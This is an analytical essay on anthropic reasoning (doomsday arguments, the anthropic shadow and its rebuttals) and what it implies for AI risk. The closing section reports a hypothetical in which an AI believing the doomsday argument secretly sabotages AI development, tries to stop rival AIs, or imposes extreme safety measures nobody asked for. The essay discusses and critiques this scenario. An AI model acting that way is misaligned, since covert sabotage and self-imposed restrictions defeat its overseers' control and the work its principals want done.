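In 2021, Karnofsky began a series of essays about what he called the most important century by answering the suspicion that we cannot be so special. He thought AI might let a civilisation start spreading through the galaxy within decades. He agreed that this sounded wild, but argued that every other view was wild too. If the technology takes a thousand or even a hundred thousand years to arrive, we still live in a tiny sliver of the galaxy's history, just before its first civilisation spreads. If nobody ever leaves, either we die out or our descendants spend billions of years on one planet while the rest of the galaxy lies empty.

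This is a good answer to the suspicion that any claim to live in a special time must be wrong, since the alternative views don't make our time ordinary either. It is a weaker answer to MacAskill's arithmetic. A sceptic can agree that the next hundred thousand years are extraordinary and still ask why this century should be the decisive one. If each of those thousand centuries were equally likely to be decisive, the chance would be 0.1%, at the bottom of MacAskill's range. Raising it to 10% or more requires evidence about AI in particular.

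MacAskill (2022), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, kept the arguments from the low prior and from growing influence. Mogensen (2023), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, replied that the definition of an influential time was ambiguous and criticised both arguments. By then, evidence about AI was arriving quickly. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had informally been comparing two ways of predicting events, extending broad historical trends and working out in detail how particular things behave. He said the second had done better on the coronavirus, solar power and AI. He also said he now had a concrete reason to think the next five to ten years were special, because investment in AI was growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once.

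MacAskill did not need to adopt Ord's prior to change his mind. He had come to think that detailed reasoning about technology was more reliable than he had assumed, which justified a larger Bayes factor for the evidence. The argument from SSA had established how strong that evidence needed to be, and later events had added to it.

### Mogensen's second doomsday argument

In a note he added in March 2020, MacAskill explained that his prior follows from SSA. If civilisation lasts n centuries, a randomly chosen person has about a 1/n chance of living in the most influential one. He was arguing against the combined claim that we live in the most influential century and have an enormous future ahead. A low probability for that combination could mean that our century is not pivotal, as he concluded, or that there is no enormous future.

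Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, works out this more alarming possibility in *Doomsday rings twice*. He defines a person's importance as the largest expected change, good or bad, that any action open to them would make to the value of all human history, compared with making no difference. A person can therefore be important without succeeding, or without even trying.

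Mogensen assumes that ten billion people live through the time of perils, that each of them can slightly change the chance of extinction, and that nobody else is as important. If we are among them and humanity dies out during this period, about 100 billion people will ever have lived, and we are in the most important 10%. If humanity survives instead, the total may be 100 trillion, and we are in the most important 0.01%.

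Under SSA, a random person is 1,000 times as likely to be this important if the future is short. Suppose that ordinary evidence gives early extinction a probability of 5%. Harris, in a *Summary* of the paper, updates using odds, which start at 1 to 19. Multiplying by 1,000 gives 1,000 to 19, or a probability of about 98%. The result is not very sensitive to the totals. If 200 billion people have lived by the time of an early extinction, the factor is 500 and the probability is about 96%.

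This argument looks like the doomsday argument with importance in place of birth rank. Mogensen nevertheless thinks that SIA, which cancels the doomsday argument, does not cancel this one, because the older argument has a flaw that the new one lacks.

His reasoning begins with the Presumptuous Philosopher, who uses SIA to be sure that the more populous universe is the real one. She does not know her birth rank, so she cannot use it to return to even odds. But she does know that she is here now, and that exactly one person occupies her place and time whichever theory is true. Under SSA, the more people there are, the less likely a random person is to be at that place and time. This evidence therefore cancels the effect of SIA without a birth rank.

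Mogensen says that, if this is right, we still cannot revive the old argument by applying birth rank afterwards, because birth rank then contains no new information. The people who exist only in the long future are all born after us. Once you know that your place is one that somebody occupies even in the short future, you know that you were born before all of them, and this is the only part of your birth rank that favours extinction. He compares it with a witness named Madhav who reports that a mugger wore a blue jumper. Once you know this, hearing that Madhav reported either a blue jumper or a green elephant tells you nothing more.

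Importance is different, according to Mogensen, because you cannot infer it from "I am here now". It therefore counts as fresh evidence, and SIA cannot cancel it because SIA has already gone to cancelling the evidence of your location. With his figures, the steps are:

| Step | Effect on the odds of early extinction | Odds of early extinction to long future |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evidence | none | 1 to 19 |
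| SIA, since the long future has 1,000 times as many people | divide by 1,000 | 1 to 19,000 |
| "I am here now", under SSA | multiply by 1,000 | 1 to 19 |
| Birth rank, which location already implies | none | 1 to 19 |
| Importance, under SSA | multiply by 1,000 | 1,000 to 19 |

The third step is the weak point. Everyone who ever lives can truthfully think "I am here now", so it is hard to see how the thought could be evidence for a small population. It can be evidence only if "here" refers to one particular place. But in Mogensen's example, the person at our place is equally important whether or not humanity survives. Once you have accounted for being at that place, your importance should give you no further evidence about survival.

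Mogensen answers that what matters is how you describe your location to yourself. You can know that you are "here" without knowing that "here" is Earth in a time of perils, so you can still learn that your location is important. It seems doubtful that this justifies a second factor of 1,000, since the first came from treating "here" as a definite spot. Someone who applies SIA by counting people in our situation avoids the puzzle, because both futures contain ten billion such people and the odds stay at 1 to 19. Someone who uses only SSA gets 98%, but the old doomsday argument had already led them to that conclusion.

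### Powerlessness and the case for work on AI

Even if the update is valid, Mogensen does not think we have to accept a 98% chance of doom. The argument works only if our importance is rare, so we could instead revise our beliefs so that it seems ordinary. Perhaps the danger never falls, and most people in history live under a similar threat. But a 15% risk of extinction in every century would make extinction more likely than not within 450 years and 99% likely within 3,000, so this is still a bleak view. Or perhaps the danger returns in the very distant future, when the stars burn out. People then would have far fewer future lives to save, so they would still be less important than we are.

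The remaining possibility is that we have almost no influence over what happens, because problems on this scale may be too complex for anyone's efforts to matter. Our century could still be the decisive one even if we could do little to change the outcome. We would then be no more important than most people who will live after us, so the factor of 1,000 disappears. Mogensen is undecided, though he leans towards lowering his confidence in our influence.

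MacAskill's view that later people will be better placed to shape the future offers another possible solution. It would work only if people at least as important as we are were common through much of a long future. A single more influential century, with ten billion such people, would reduce the factor only from 1,000 to 500.

Mogensen's examples are campaigning for nuclear disarmament and spreading awareness of the risks from synthetic biology, but powerlessness would matter just as much for AI. He cites a calculation by Bostrom that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. That cut is 10^-8, so the calculation implies at least 10^16 future lives. Suppose a person in a safe later age could do at most about ten lives' worth of good. Someone working on AI risk would be no more important than that only if they could change the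 risk by at most about 10^-15, ten million times less than in Bostrom's example. A larger future would make this limit smaller still, so it does not restore the case for working on AI risk. The leverage penalty has the same effect.

Powerlessness would weaken the case for work on AI risk more than the simulation argument does. Under the simulation argument, preventing an AI disaster would still have most of its benefit for people now alive. Under powerlessness, that benefit is lost too, because a project that hardly changes the risk hardly helps anyone, present or future. If we accept the high chance of doom instead, the work keeps some value. Lowering the ordinary estimate of extinction from 5% to 4% would raise the chance of survival after Mogensen's update from 1.9% to 2.3%.

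Mogensen says he is not sure whether the expected value of reducing extinction risk would fall far enough that it should no longer be a high priority. Much depends on how far one has to revise one's beliefs, and even a small remaining chance of real influence could have a great deal of expected value.

In the 2025 interview, MacAskill recalled attending seminars in 2012 and 2013 for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He found them frustrating and expected them to have little effect, but he now thinks the ideas have been enormously influential in how people talk about AI. This is ordinary evidence that a few people can change a debate, though it doesn't show that they have made a disaster less likely.

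## What our survival so far shows about risk, 2005 to 2024

Toby Ord's rule for estimating when a decisive event will come treats about 2,000 centuries without one as evidence that such events are rare. The anthropic shadow argument challenges this step, because anyone here to count the centuries will find that none had such an event, however great the danger was. Many people who worried about existential risk came to accept the argument, and some used it against those who found humanity's long survival reassuring.

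### A limit on cosmic disasters

In 2000 a group of physicists reported on whether a new particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York, could destroy the Earth. Its collisions might make a black hole, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that converts ordinary matter into its own kind. They might also set off vacuum decay, in which a bubble of altered space spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. The physicists reasoned that cosmic rays cause far more such collisions and would almost certainly have set off any of these disasters already.

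In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, an extended version of a short paper in *Nature*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) objected that the Earth's survival cannot show that these disasters are rare. Even if something sterilised the average region of space every 10,000 years, observers would still find themselves in a region that had so far escaped.

They looked for evidence that would not be distorted by this effect. For black holes and strangelets, they could use other planets. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed in 4.6 billion years, and we would probably be alive to notice if one had. Vacuum decay can't be checked this way, because the bubble would reach us at the same moment as its light.

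To estimate the risk of vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date when the Earth formed. If disasters strike a region at random, once every τ billion years on average, the chance that the region survives until time t is e^(−t/τ). If τ is one billion years, a planet that formed four billion years later than another is about 55 times less likely to have escaped, since e^4 is about 55. Most observers would therefore live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Using an estimate of when habitable planets form, Tegmark and Bostrom calculated the chance that an observer's planet would have formed as late as ours or later. It is below 5% if τ is less than 2.5 billion years, and below 0.1% if τ is less than 1.1 billion years. They did not need to know how long observers take to evolve, because that time reduces every planet's chance of survival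 by the same factor.

In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom concluded that natural disasters capable of destroying the Earth, such as vacuum decay, happen at most about once in a billion years. Physicists at Brookhaven had estimated that nature would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as their collider, so the risk from the collider is below one in a trillion per year.

Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, objected that Tegmark and Bostrom's conclusion did not follow from their assumptions, but withdrew the paper two days later. In the extended version of their own paper, dated the day of the withdrawal, Tegmark and Bostrom thank him for spotting loopholes in an earlier draft. A column on BioEd Online reported that something sterilises a habitable planet every 1.1 billion years, but the calculation shows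 only that this happens no more often than that. The limit also covers only natural disasters, because Tegmark and Bostrom excluded nuclear war, engineered microbes and anything else that becomes possible only with new technology.

### The overconfidence factor

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gave the idea its name and a simple model. A planet faces one possible catastrophe, such as a supervolcano eruption, which happens with probability P. If it happens, people survive with probability Q.

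Suppose that P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, and picture 1,000 such planets. On 500 of them the volcano never erupts. On the other 500 it does, and people survive on 50. That leaves 550 planets with people, and only 50 of these, one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. In general, the share is:

P(eruption | people exist) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković and colleagues divided the true probability by this share to get an overconfidence factor:

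P / P(eruption | people exist) = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

"Anthropic Shadow" (2010) gives the example of an eruption that has a probability of 0.5 and that humanity would have a 0.1 chance of surviving. Humanity's overall chance of survival is then 0.55, and the paper concludes that the true probability of the eruption is 0.55 / 0.1 = 5.5 times what the survivors would estimate. Its table keeps the probability of the eruption at 0.5 and lowers the chance of surviving it.

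| Chance of surviving an eruption (Q) | Surviving planets with an eruption in their past | Overconfidence factor |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 1 |
| 50% | 33% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 9.1% | 5.5 |
| 1% | 1.0% | 50.5 |

"Anthropic Shadow" (2010) calculates the factor by which we underestimate the probability of a catastrophe when we rely on the historical record. The factor grows without limit as Q, the chance that humanity survives the catastrophe, approaches zero. The paper therefore concludes that history should give us no confidence at all about the probability of events that would certainly kill everyone.

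They saw a possible trace of the effect in a chart of known impact craters by size and age. The chart has no large, recent craters, and a very large recent impact would have left nobody to draw the chart. They thought the effect mattered most for asteroids, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and giant solar flares, because people estimate how often these occur at least partly from traces on Earth. It should matter less where astronomers can count events elsewhere. They named AI among the man-made risks but did not apply the model to it, and noted that we can usually learn little from deep history about hazards that humans create.

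Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, applied similar reasoning to our own species. If natural causes had a constant 7 in 100,000 chance of wiping us out each year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years, as humans have, would be e^(−14), or about one in 1.2 million, so the true rate is very probably lower. But they worried that a species might need a long time before it could study its own past. If that always took nearly 200,000 years, every species able to ask about its risk would find a record as long as ours, however high the risk was. They tested several assumptions about how long it takes and judged that their upper limit still held. A low natural risk suggests that most of the danger to humanity comes from its own technology, which is the usual view among people who worry about AI.

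### From volcanoes to the Cold War and AI

The argument spread quickly in simplified form. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster*, repeated the point that a decline in recorded disasters might be "a purely anthropic effect". A commenter replied that the risk of a planet-killing impact probably has fallen over time. The EA Forum's topic page, *Anthropic shadow*, presents the bias as established fact and applies it to any estimate of extinction risk based on observed frequencies. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), a widely read book on existential risk, describes the shadow as a form of survivorship bias, the mistake of treating the survivors of an event as typical of everyone who went through it.

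The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, despite several narrow escapes, and one might infer that the risk was never very high. Reed's *Nuclear Fine-Tuning and the Illusion of Teleology* compares this inference with the argument that a creator chose the constants of physics, since they seem finely tuned for life. A common reply is that there may be many worlds with different constants, and that we naturally find ourselves in one that allows life. Reed argues that anyone who accepts this reply should also accept that many worlds may have had a Cold War, that most may have destroyed themselves, and that our survival does not show the risk was low.

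Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, and Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, have argued that people overestimated the dangers of technologies we now use safely, so they are probably overestimating the dangers of AI. *AI risk and survivorship bias*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, objects that this sample contains only technologies that turned out to be safe. The objection is fair, but it does not depend on the anthropic shadow. Leaded petrol and asbestos did great harm, but many people survived to record it, so anyone can correct the sample by adding them. Observers could add any harmful technology except one that would have killed everyone.

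Others have applied the anthropic shadow to the future. akarlin (2025), in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, supposes that AI as capable as humans is close and would probably kill everyone. Most observers in history would then live in worlds where something had stopped it. He concludes that we should expect a disaster that sets AI back by years or decades, such as a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. One commenter called this belief in magic under another name. The self-indication assumption (SIA), which counts people in our situation, gives no reason to expect a war, because worlds with the war and worlds without it contain the same people in 2025. SIA would give a reason only if surviving civilisations ran many simulations of our time.

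### The critics on the forums

In 2022 Toby Crisford asked on the EA Forum how the argument would work if nobody died. In his example, each eruption has some chance of turning the sky permanently from blue to green. People who still have a blue sky will, on average, have fewer eruptions in their past than the true rate would suggest. But if they know how many eruptions there have been, they learn nothing more about the rate from the colour of the sky. A blue sky makes a low count more likely for any given rate, but it is also evidence that the rate is low, and the two effects cancel.

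The shadow argument must therefore depend on something special about existence. One possibility is that you should never treat your own survival as evidence, since you could not have observed anything else. Crisford tested this with a thought experiment about two guns, one of which fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pick one at random, point it at yourself, pull the trigger and live, and then you have to play again. If your survival were not evidence about which gun you hold, you would have no reason to keep it rather than swap. But a player who plans to swap survives both rounds about once in 1,000 games, since one of the two shots must come from the deadly gun, while a player who plans to keep the same gun survives about half the time. A commenter who had defended the shadow with a formal model later withdrew the defence.

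Christopher King argued on LessWrong in 2023 that people who reason by the anthropic shadow would want to stop if they thought about it beforehand. In his example, a coin has sides marked zero and one, and it is equally likely to be fair or to always land on zero. If it ever lands on one, you die. Before each flip, you give a probability that it will land on one. Whether or not you live, your friend Timmy then gets up to 1,000 cookies, depending on how close your forecast was, under a rule that rewards honest forecasts.

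You have seen seven zeros. If this tells you nothing, the coin is still equally likely to be either kind, and p is 25%. By ordinary reasoning, a fair coin lands on zero seven times in a row once in 128 tries, so:

P(fair | seven zeros) = (1/128) / (1 + 1/128) = 1/129

The chance of a one is half of that, or 1/258. If you choose your forecasts before the game starts, 1/258 is the better answer for this round, and Timmy loses about 30 cookies on average by saying 25%.

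King generalised this by treating a person who dies as an agent who carries on but can only do nothing. Events in the world go exactly as before, so the best plan is the same. But the person never ceases to exist, so no selection effect can arise. This works well for someone who can plan before the danger begins. It is less clear whether it works for dangers that came before the person's birth, which include nearly all of those in the geological record, and King admitted to being puzzled by them.

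Jessica Taylor applied the two standard rules directly to those cases in the same year. She had expected the self-sampling assumption (SSA) to support the shadow, at least in a universe with only one inhabited planet, but found that it does not. In her model, a cold war is equally likely to carry a 99% or a 10% risk of extinction. One billion people live before it and, if humanity survives, another billion live after it. You find yourself living after it.

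Under SSA, that finding has two parts. Humanity has to survive, and then half of all the people who ever live come after the war:

P(living after | high risk) = 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005

P(living after | low risk) = 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

The odds are 90 to 1 in favour of the low risk, so the chance that the risk was high falls from 50% to about 1%. SIA gives the same answer, because every world where you could be alive after the war has two billion people. The two rules differ only when the worlds that fit your evidence have different populations.

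Taylor also reported Michael Vassar's point that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, whose descendants would rebuild and could read about it. If nuclear war were very likely, most people would therefore expect to find one in their past, but we find none in ours.

### Jack, Jill and the dog

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, gives the fullest version of the rebuttal. He imagines a planet with one person in each generation. Before each generation, a supervolcano erupts with unknown probability p, and people survive each eruption with known probability q. Jack, who lives in generation n, finds traces of k eruptions, none of them fatal. Thomas asks what Jack should conclude about p.

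The probability of exactly k eruptions, all survived, is:

P(k eruptions, none fatal) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k) × q^k

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n generations had an eruption. Neither C(n, k) nor q^k contains p, so they do not help Jack choose between values of p. The remaining factor, p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k), is the formula for a coin that lands heads k times in n flips. It is highest when p = k/n, the frequency Jack observed, and the peak gets sharper as the record gets longer.

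The shadow argument gets a different answer because it uses only part of this formula. The full formula multiplies the probability that humanity survives n generations by the probability of k eruptions given that it survives. In the example below, Q = 0.1 as before, and Jack is in generation 11 and finds one eruption. The table compares two values of p, the observed frequency of 1/11 and 1/2, which is 5.5 times as high.

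| | p = 1/11 | p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives 11 generations | 39% | 0.14% |
| One eruption, given that it survives | 9.9% | 39% |
| Both | 3.9% | 0.054% |

The second row shows the anthropic shadow. Given that people survived, a single eruption is about four times as likely under the high rate as under the low one. But the first row favours the low rate by about 280 to 1, because people would hardly ever survive so long on a planet with frequent deadly eruptions. Together, the two rows favour the low rate by about 72 to 1.

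Thomas calls the mistake a form of base-rate neglect, like trusting a medical test without asking how common the disease is. The 2010 calculation was correct, but for a different question. If you already know that p is 1/2, you should expect survivors to find eruptions at a frequency of about 1/11, but that doesn't mean survivors who find a frequency of 1/11 should conclude that p is 1/2. The more general model in the paper by Ćirković and colleagues contains the same formula that Thomas uses, with different letters, and it also peaks at the observed frequency.

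Thomas uses two intermediate cases to answer the possible objection that a formula for coins leaves out what is special about being a survivor. In the first, Barking Dog, Jacob flips a coin many times to find out how biased it is. His dog, Gemma, has a known chance of barking whenever she sees heads, but she never barks. Once Jacob has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from her silence. The heads correspond to eruptions, and the barks to fatal eruptions.

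In the second case, Jill lives on Mars, where there is no danger of extinction, and studies the Earth's history. She learns everything Jack knows about the eruptions. Unlike Jack, she could have found that humanity had died out, so she should estimate p from the frequency of eruptions, as Jacob does. Being Jack rather than Jill gives Jack no reason to estimate p differently. Whatever the value of p, the facts they share leave exactly two possibilities for who he is, and he has no reason to think that one of them is likelier when eruptions are common, so he should agree with Jill.

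The step from the dog example to the Mars example is the most open to dispute. Unlike a bark, an eruption can change how many people ever live, and under SSA that number affects what you should believe. Thomas replies that if you know the chance of an event, your confidence should match it, and that applying this ordinary rule shouldn't require a theory of how many people exist. Someone who rejects his reply is left with the doomsday argument, but that would not support the anthropic shadow, because it applies to Jill as much as to Jack.

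He also reworks the fishing net example. If somebody who knew the pond designed the net to catch every fish in it, the large holes are evidence that there are no small fish. The strength of evidence from survivors also depends on how they were selected. If a researcher looks for people who have reached 100 on a Mediterranean diet, their healthy hearts show nothing about the diet. If the researcher chose them when they were young and they all lived to 100, the diet looks very good. In both examples the observer could not have seen anything else, yet the evidence is worthless in one version and strong in the other.

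The same correction applies to the other two papers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took it as given that humans had become able to study their past, and asked what else they could learn from the 200,000 years. But humans had to survive to become able to do so, which is evidence of a low risk. When Thomas puts that evidence back, the selection effect disappears, and the record again favours an annual risk of one in 100 million over one of 7 in 100,000 by about a million to one. For vacuum decay, he replaces the method based on the Earth's formation date with the fact that nothing has destroyed our region in 13.7 billion years. Ignoring the shadow in this way gives a more reassuring limit, raising the minimum average time between disasters at the 5% level from 2.5 billion years to about 4.5 billion.

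Several readers on the EA Forum found the paper convincing. One said that effective altruists had long talked casually about the shadow and often took it for granted. Another thought they had been quick to accept it because thoughtful people had endorsed it.

### When part of the shadow might remain

Crisford had found one way to make the argument work. There must be a great many inhabited planets, and your reference class must contain only observers at the same point in their planet's history as you. Taylor's numbers show what this does. Suppose that a million planets go through a cold war, that the risk is the same on all of them, and that it is equally likely to be 99% or 10%. If it is high, people on 10,000 planets survive. If it is low, people on 900,000 do. The odds that someone living after the war should give depend on the rule:

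| Rule | Odds that the risk was low |
|---|---|
| SIA | 90 to 1 |
| SSA, with everyone who ever lives in the reference class | 48 to 1 |
| SSA, with only people who live after their cold war | 1 to 1 |

In the last row, survival gives no information, because everyone in the reference class has survived, whatever the risk was. The estimate of thirteen collider failures in the 2008 LessWrong discussion rests on a similar choice of reference class. Crisford thought this choice too arbitrary to rely on. Outside a toy model, it is unclear which aliens are at the same point in history as us. They might be those living 4.5 billion years after their planet formed, or those who have had language for as long as we have. Bostrom had set aside the doomsday argument for a similar reason, and Crisford thought the anthropic shadow should be set aside too.

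The planets must also all have the same risk. If half had the high risk and half the low, 90 times as many survivors would live on the safer planets, and all three rules would give odds of 90 to 1 for the low risk. A shared risk is plausible for vacuum decay, since the laws of physics are presumably the same everywhere, but much less plausible for nuclear war, which depends on leaders, weapons and luck. Reed's many worlds therefore support the case for a dangerous Cold War only if the danger was similar in all of them and we count only the survivors.

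As with Bostrom's telepathic survey, the Earth's long history is little evidence of how many other planets are safe for life. This claim is close to the shadow argument, but it does not imply that our own planet is more dangerous.

Turchin defends a different form of the anthropic shadow in *A Pin and a Balloon*, written in 2022 with two anonymous co-authors. He supposes that a natural nuclear reactor in the Earth's core might explode at random and sterilise the planet, with a half-life of 100 million years. The Earth is 45 half-lives old, so the chance of lasting this long would be about one in 35 trillion. Even if we have been that lucky, we can still expect tens of millions of years more, which he thinks is plenty of time to settle other planets. He worries that a small human action could set off a long-overdue disaster, as a pin bursts an overinflated balloon, and he calls this anthropic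 fragility.

His main example is the climate. Past warm periods suggest that it would take at least 15°C of warming to trigger a runaway change to a "moist greenhouse", about 45°C hotter than today. Turchin argues that the anthropic shadow makes this record unreliable and that we should divide the threshold by about ten, in which case warming could reach it this century. The factor of ten seems to come from his estimates of how far the shadow shortens a planet's remaining life, and it isn't clear why it should apply to degrees of warming.

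Turchin anticipates the objection from SIA. If reactors have a half-life of 100 million years in one universe and 200 million in another, the second will have about six million times as many habitable planets today, so we probably live there. (He gives the figure as 500 million, apparently by mistake.) However, SIA can only be used to compare possible worlds. If every Earth-like planet is fragile, there is no safer kind for us to live on. Turchin calls this shared risk the baseline level of the shadow.

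This is right, but it does not show that such a baseline exists. Someone unsure whether planets are fragile should still treat 4.5 billion years of survival as strong evidence that they aren't. Outweighing that would take strong evidence from elsewhere, such as models of how climates work, and some exists. Turchin cites a 2020 study in which Tyrrell simulated the histories of many Earth-like planets and found that chance played a significant part in keeping them habitable. If such models are good enough, we should accept the danger they imply even though we survived it. This is an ordinary weighing of evidence and doesn't require a correction for being observers.

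The pin is a better argument than the balloon because what humans are now doing may never have happened in nature. Carbon dioxide is rising faster than it did in earlier warm periods. The physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that cosmic rays produce debris moving at nearly the speed of light, while a collider can leave its debris almost at rest relative to the Earth, giving it longer to do harm. In both cases the past is a poor guide because the event is new, and it would be just as poor a guide for Jill on Mars.

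### A short record of a new technology

For AI, the length of the record matters far more than any selection effect. The table gives the chance of surviving three periods at different constant yearly risks of extinction. Ten years is a generous estimate of how long powerful general-purpose AI has existed, 80 years is roughly the age of nuclear weapons, and 200,000 years is roughly the age of our species.

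| Yearly risk of extinction | Ten years | 80 years | 200,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99.4% | about 1 in 1.2 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 92% | practically zero |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 45% | practically zero |
| 1 in 20 | 60% | 1.7% | practically zero |

Humanity's two hundred thousand years of survival rule out even a small constant risk of extinction from natural causes. Eighty years with nuclear weapons make a yearly extinction risk of 5% very doubtful but leave 1% quite possible. Ten years with AI rule out very little. Someone who started out thinking yearly risks of 1% and 0.1% equally likely should, after ten safe years, still give the higher figure a probability of 48%. Someone who accepts the anthropic shadow argument would leave it at 50%.

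The risk from AI is also unlikely to have stayed constant, because the systems have changed so much. A safe decade with weaker systems is therefore poor evidence about the risk from much stronger ones. The argument from older technologies has the same weakness, even when the sample includes harmful ones. The record of those technologies is evidence that people often exaggerate the dangers of new inventions, but none of those inventions could plan or act by itself.

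Failures that kill few or no people leave witnesses. If AI systems deceive their users or resist correction, people can observe how often it happens, and no selection effect hides that evidence. These failures are like the eruptions that people survive, which Jack was right to count.

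## Doomsday reasoning about AI and the charge of overconfidence, 2021 to 2026

While critics argued against the anthropic shadow, other writers kept applying the doomsday argument to AI. Most published on LessWrong or the EA Forum, and their conclusions conflict. Some inferred that the enormous futures longtermists hope for will never happen. Others inferred that nobody will build superintelligent machines, that such machines will not be conscious, or that people worry too much about an AI catastrophe.

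### Discounting an enormous future

In 2022 a contributor to the EA Forum used the doomsday argument against the view that nearly all value lies in the far future. Many longtermists think there is some real chance of a civilisation with more than 10^50 years of conscious life in total. All the people born so far have lived a combined total of fewer than 10^13 years. If your present experience is a random draw from all 10^50 years, the chance that it falls within the first 10^13 is less than 10^-37. The contributor thought it far more likely that one of the premises was false, since even the chance that basic logic is unsound is higher than 10^-37.

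The calculation assumes SSA, applied to years of experience instead of people. It holds under SSA because our position would be far more ordinary in a short future than in a long one, which shifts the odds against the long future by a factor of up to 10^37. Under SIA, the odds of the long future rise by the same factor, so the premises do not conflict. The contradiction is therefore a problem only for longtermists who accept SSA, although the contributor presented it as a problem for longtermists in general.

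For people who do accept it, the contributor suggested valuing future lives in inverse proportion to their distance from us, measured by how much experience will have accumulated. This follows from SSA if you start out thinking that every order of magnitude is equally likely for the total. The chance that the total ever reaches n is then k/n, where k is the experience so far, so there is a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. Adding up the expected experience between 10^13 and 10^50 years gives:

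10^13 × ln(10^50 / 10^13) ≈ 8.5 × 10^14 years

Without the doomsday shift, the same starting assumption gives about 10^48 years of experience, so the argument removes 33 orders of magnitude from the expected future. The remainder is still more than 2,500 times the experience left to the 8 billion people now alive, if they live another 40 years on average. Someone who accepts the doomsday argument and adds up lives should therefore still put future generations first, but care much more about the nearer ones. Each tenfold increase in the total contributes the same amount, so roughly the next nine thousand years, at ten billion people, matter as much as the growth from 10^49 to 10^50.

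The contributor did not adopt this discount. They did not believe that anything in physics dooms humanity to an early end, and they concluded that we understand consciousness too little to make calculations about 10^50 years of it.

In a LessWrong discussion, someone asked why people who accept the doomsday argument work on existential risk at all, since the argument lowers the chance of a long future in proportion to that future's size. One reply was that believing you are among the first millionth of all humans takes only about 20 bits of evidence (2^20 is about a million), and that we get more than 20 bits on many questions just by reading a comment. But the evidence has to bear on how long humanity will last. Overcoming a factor of 10^37 would take 37 independent pieces of evidence, each ten times as likely to turn up if the long future is coming as if it is not, and nobody has close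 to that much evidence about the next billion years.

### Machines in the reference class

The doomsday argument's implications for AI depend on whether you could have been an AI. Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, proposed counting moments of experience and weighting each by the size of the mind that has it. Without the weighting, it would be surprising to be human, because other animals far outnumber us. But the weighting also makes it surprising to be human if superintelligent machines come to dominate the world, since their moments would carry much more weight than ours. Pereira concluded that people are less likely to build such machines than we would otherwise think.

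The LessWrong post *The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious* starts from the same surprise but concludes that AIs will probably not be conscious. It argues that if conscious AIs were going to fill the future, any observer should expect to be one of them, and we are not. The author admits that we might be a rare exception. Prehistoric humans who reasoned this way would have decided that modern civilisation was unlikely.

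Our being human is evidence against the combination of two claims, that AI minds will be very numerous and that they will be the sort of thing we could have been. It does not show which claim is false. If someone is 90% sure that AIs will be numerous and 50% sure that they will be conscious, and treats the two as independent, ruling out the combination leaves 55% of the original probability. The chance that AIs will be conscious then falls from 50% to 9%, while the chance that they will be numerous falls only from 90% to 82%. Someone who is instead 50% sure that AIs will be numerous and 90% sure that they will be conscious would reach Pereira's conclusion. Under SIA neither probability changes, because the number of people in our position is the same either way.

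*The Universe Learning Itself* (2025), a paper on the evolution of complex systems, suggests that if machine intelligences commonly outlast their makers, a randomly chosen observer in a large universe may be more likely to be artificial than biological. Bostrom's chapter *The Doomsday Argument* derives the doomsday result from the self-sampling assumption (SSA) only with the widest reference class, which would presumably include conscious machines.

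Other writers have narrowed the reference class. In *parrhesia's shortform*, parrhesia suggests that it might contain only people who reason about anthropics, a class that could end because a superintelligence answers the question and nobody needs to ask it any more. In *The Meta-Anthropic Argument*, a LessWrong author similarly points out that people puzzle over such questions mostly soon after the scientific method appears, so it is unsurprising that those who ask find themselves early in history.

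Gwern's satire *The Meta-LW Doomsday Argument* (2025) took this reasoning to an extreme by applying it to mentions of the doomsday argument on LessWrong. The site was 16 years old and had 44 such mentions. By Gott's rule there should be about 44 more, which at the same rate would end the subject in 2041. As with the other narrow classes, this one could end without anyone dying.

### If an AI applied the argument to itself

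Another EA Forum contributor asked what an advanced AI would do if it believed the doomsday argument. If it used SSA and counted only AIs, it would be 95% confident that the total amount of AI experience, past and future, is less than 20 times the amount so far. If the amount so far kept doubling, it would reach that limit after little more than four doublings, and the AI would assign a 50% probability to the end coming during the next doubling.

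The contributor feared that an AI with a drive to survive would then see other AIs as using up a limited supply of experience, and would try to stop people from building them. An AI that wanted to help humanity might secretly sabotage AI development, or impose extreme safety measures against a disaster that no ordinary evidence pointed to. The contributor multiplied eight guesses to get about a 0.1% chance of such a catastrophe, and called the figure illustrative. One guess was a 10% chance that the argument is valid for AIs. But an AI could accept an invalid argument, as the contributor noted, so that factor may not belong in the product.

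The 50% figure does follow from SSA. With steady doubling, about half of all AI experience belongs to the latest doubling. AIs that made this forecast in earlier years would have been wrong, but whenever growth stops, about half of the forecasts ever made will have been right. The argument for attacking rivals is much weaker. The AI infers from its early position that the total will be small, but that doesn't imply that experience runs out sooner when another AI has some.

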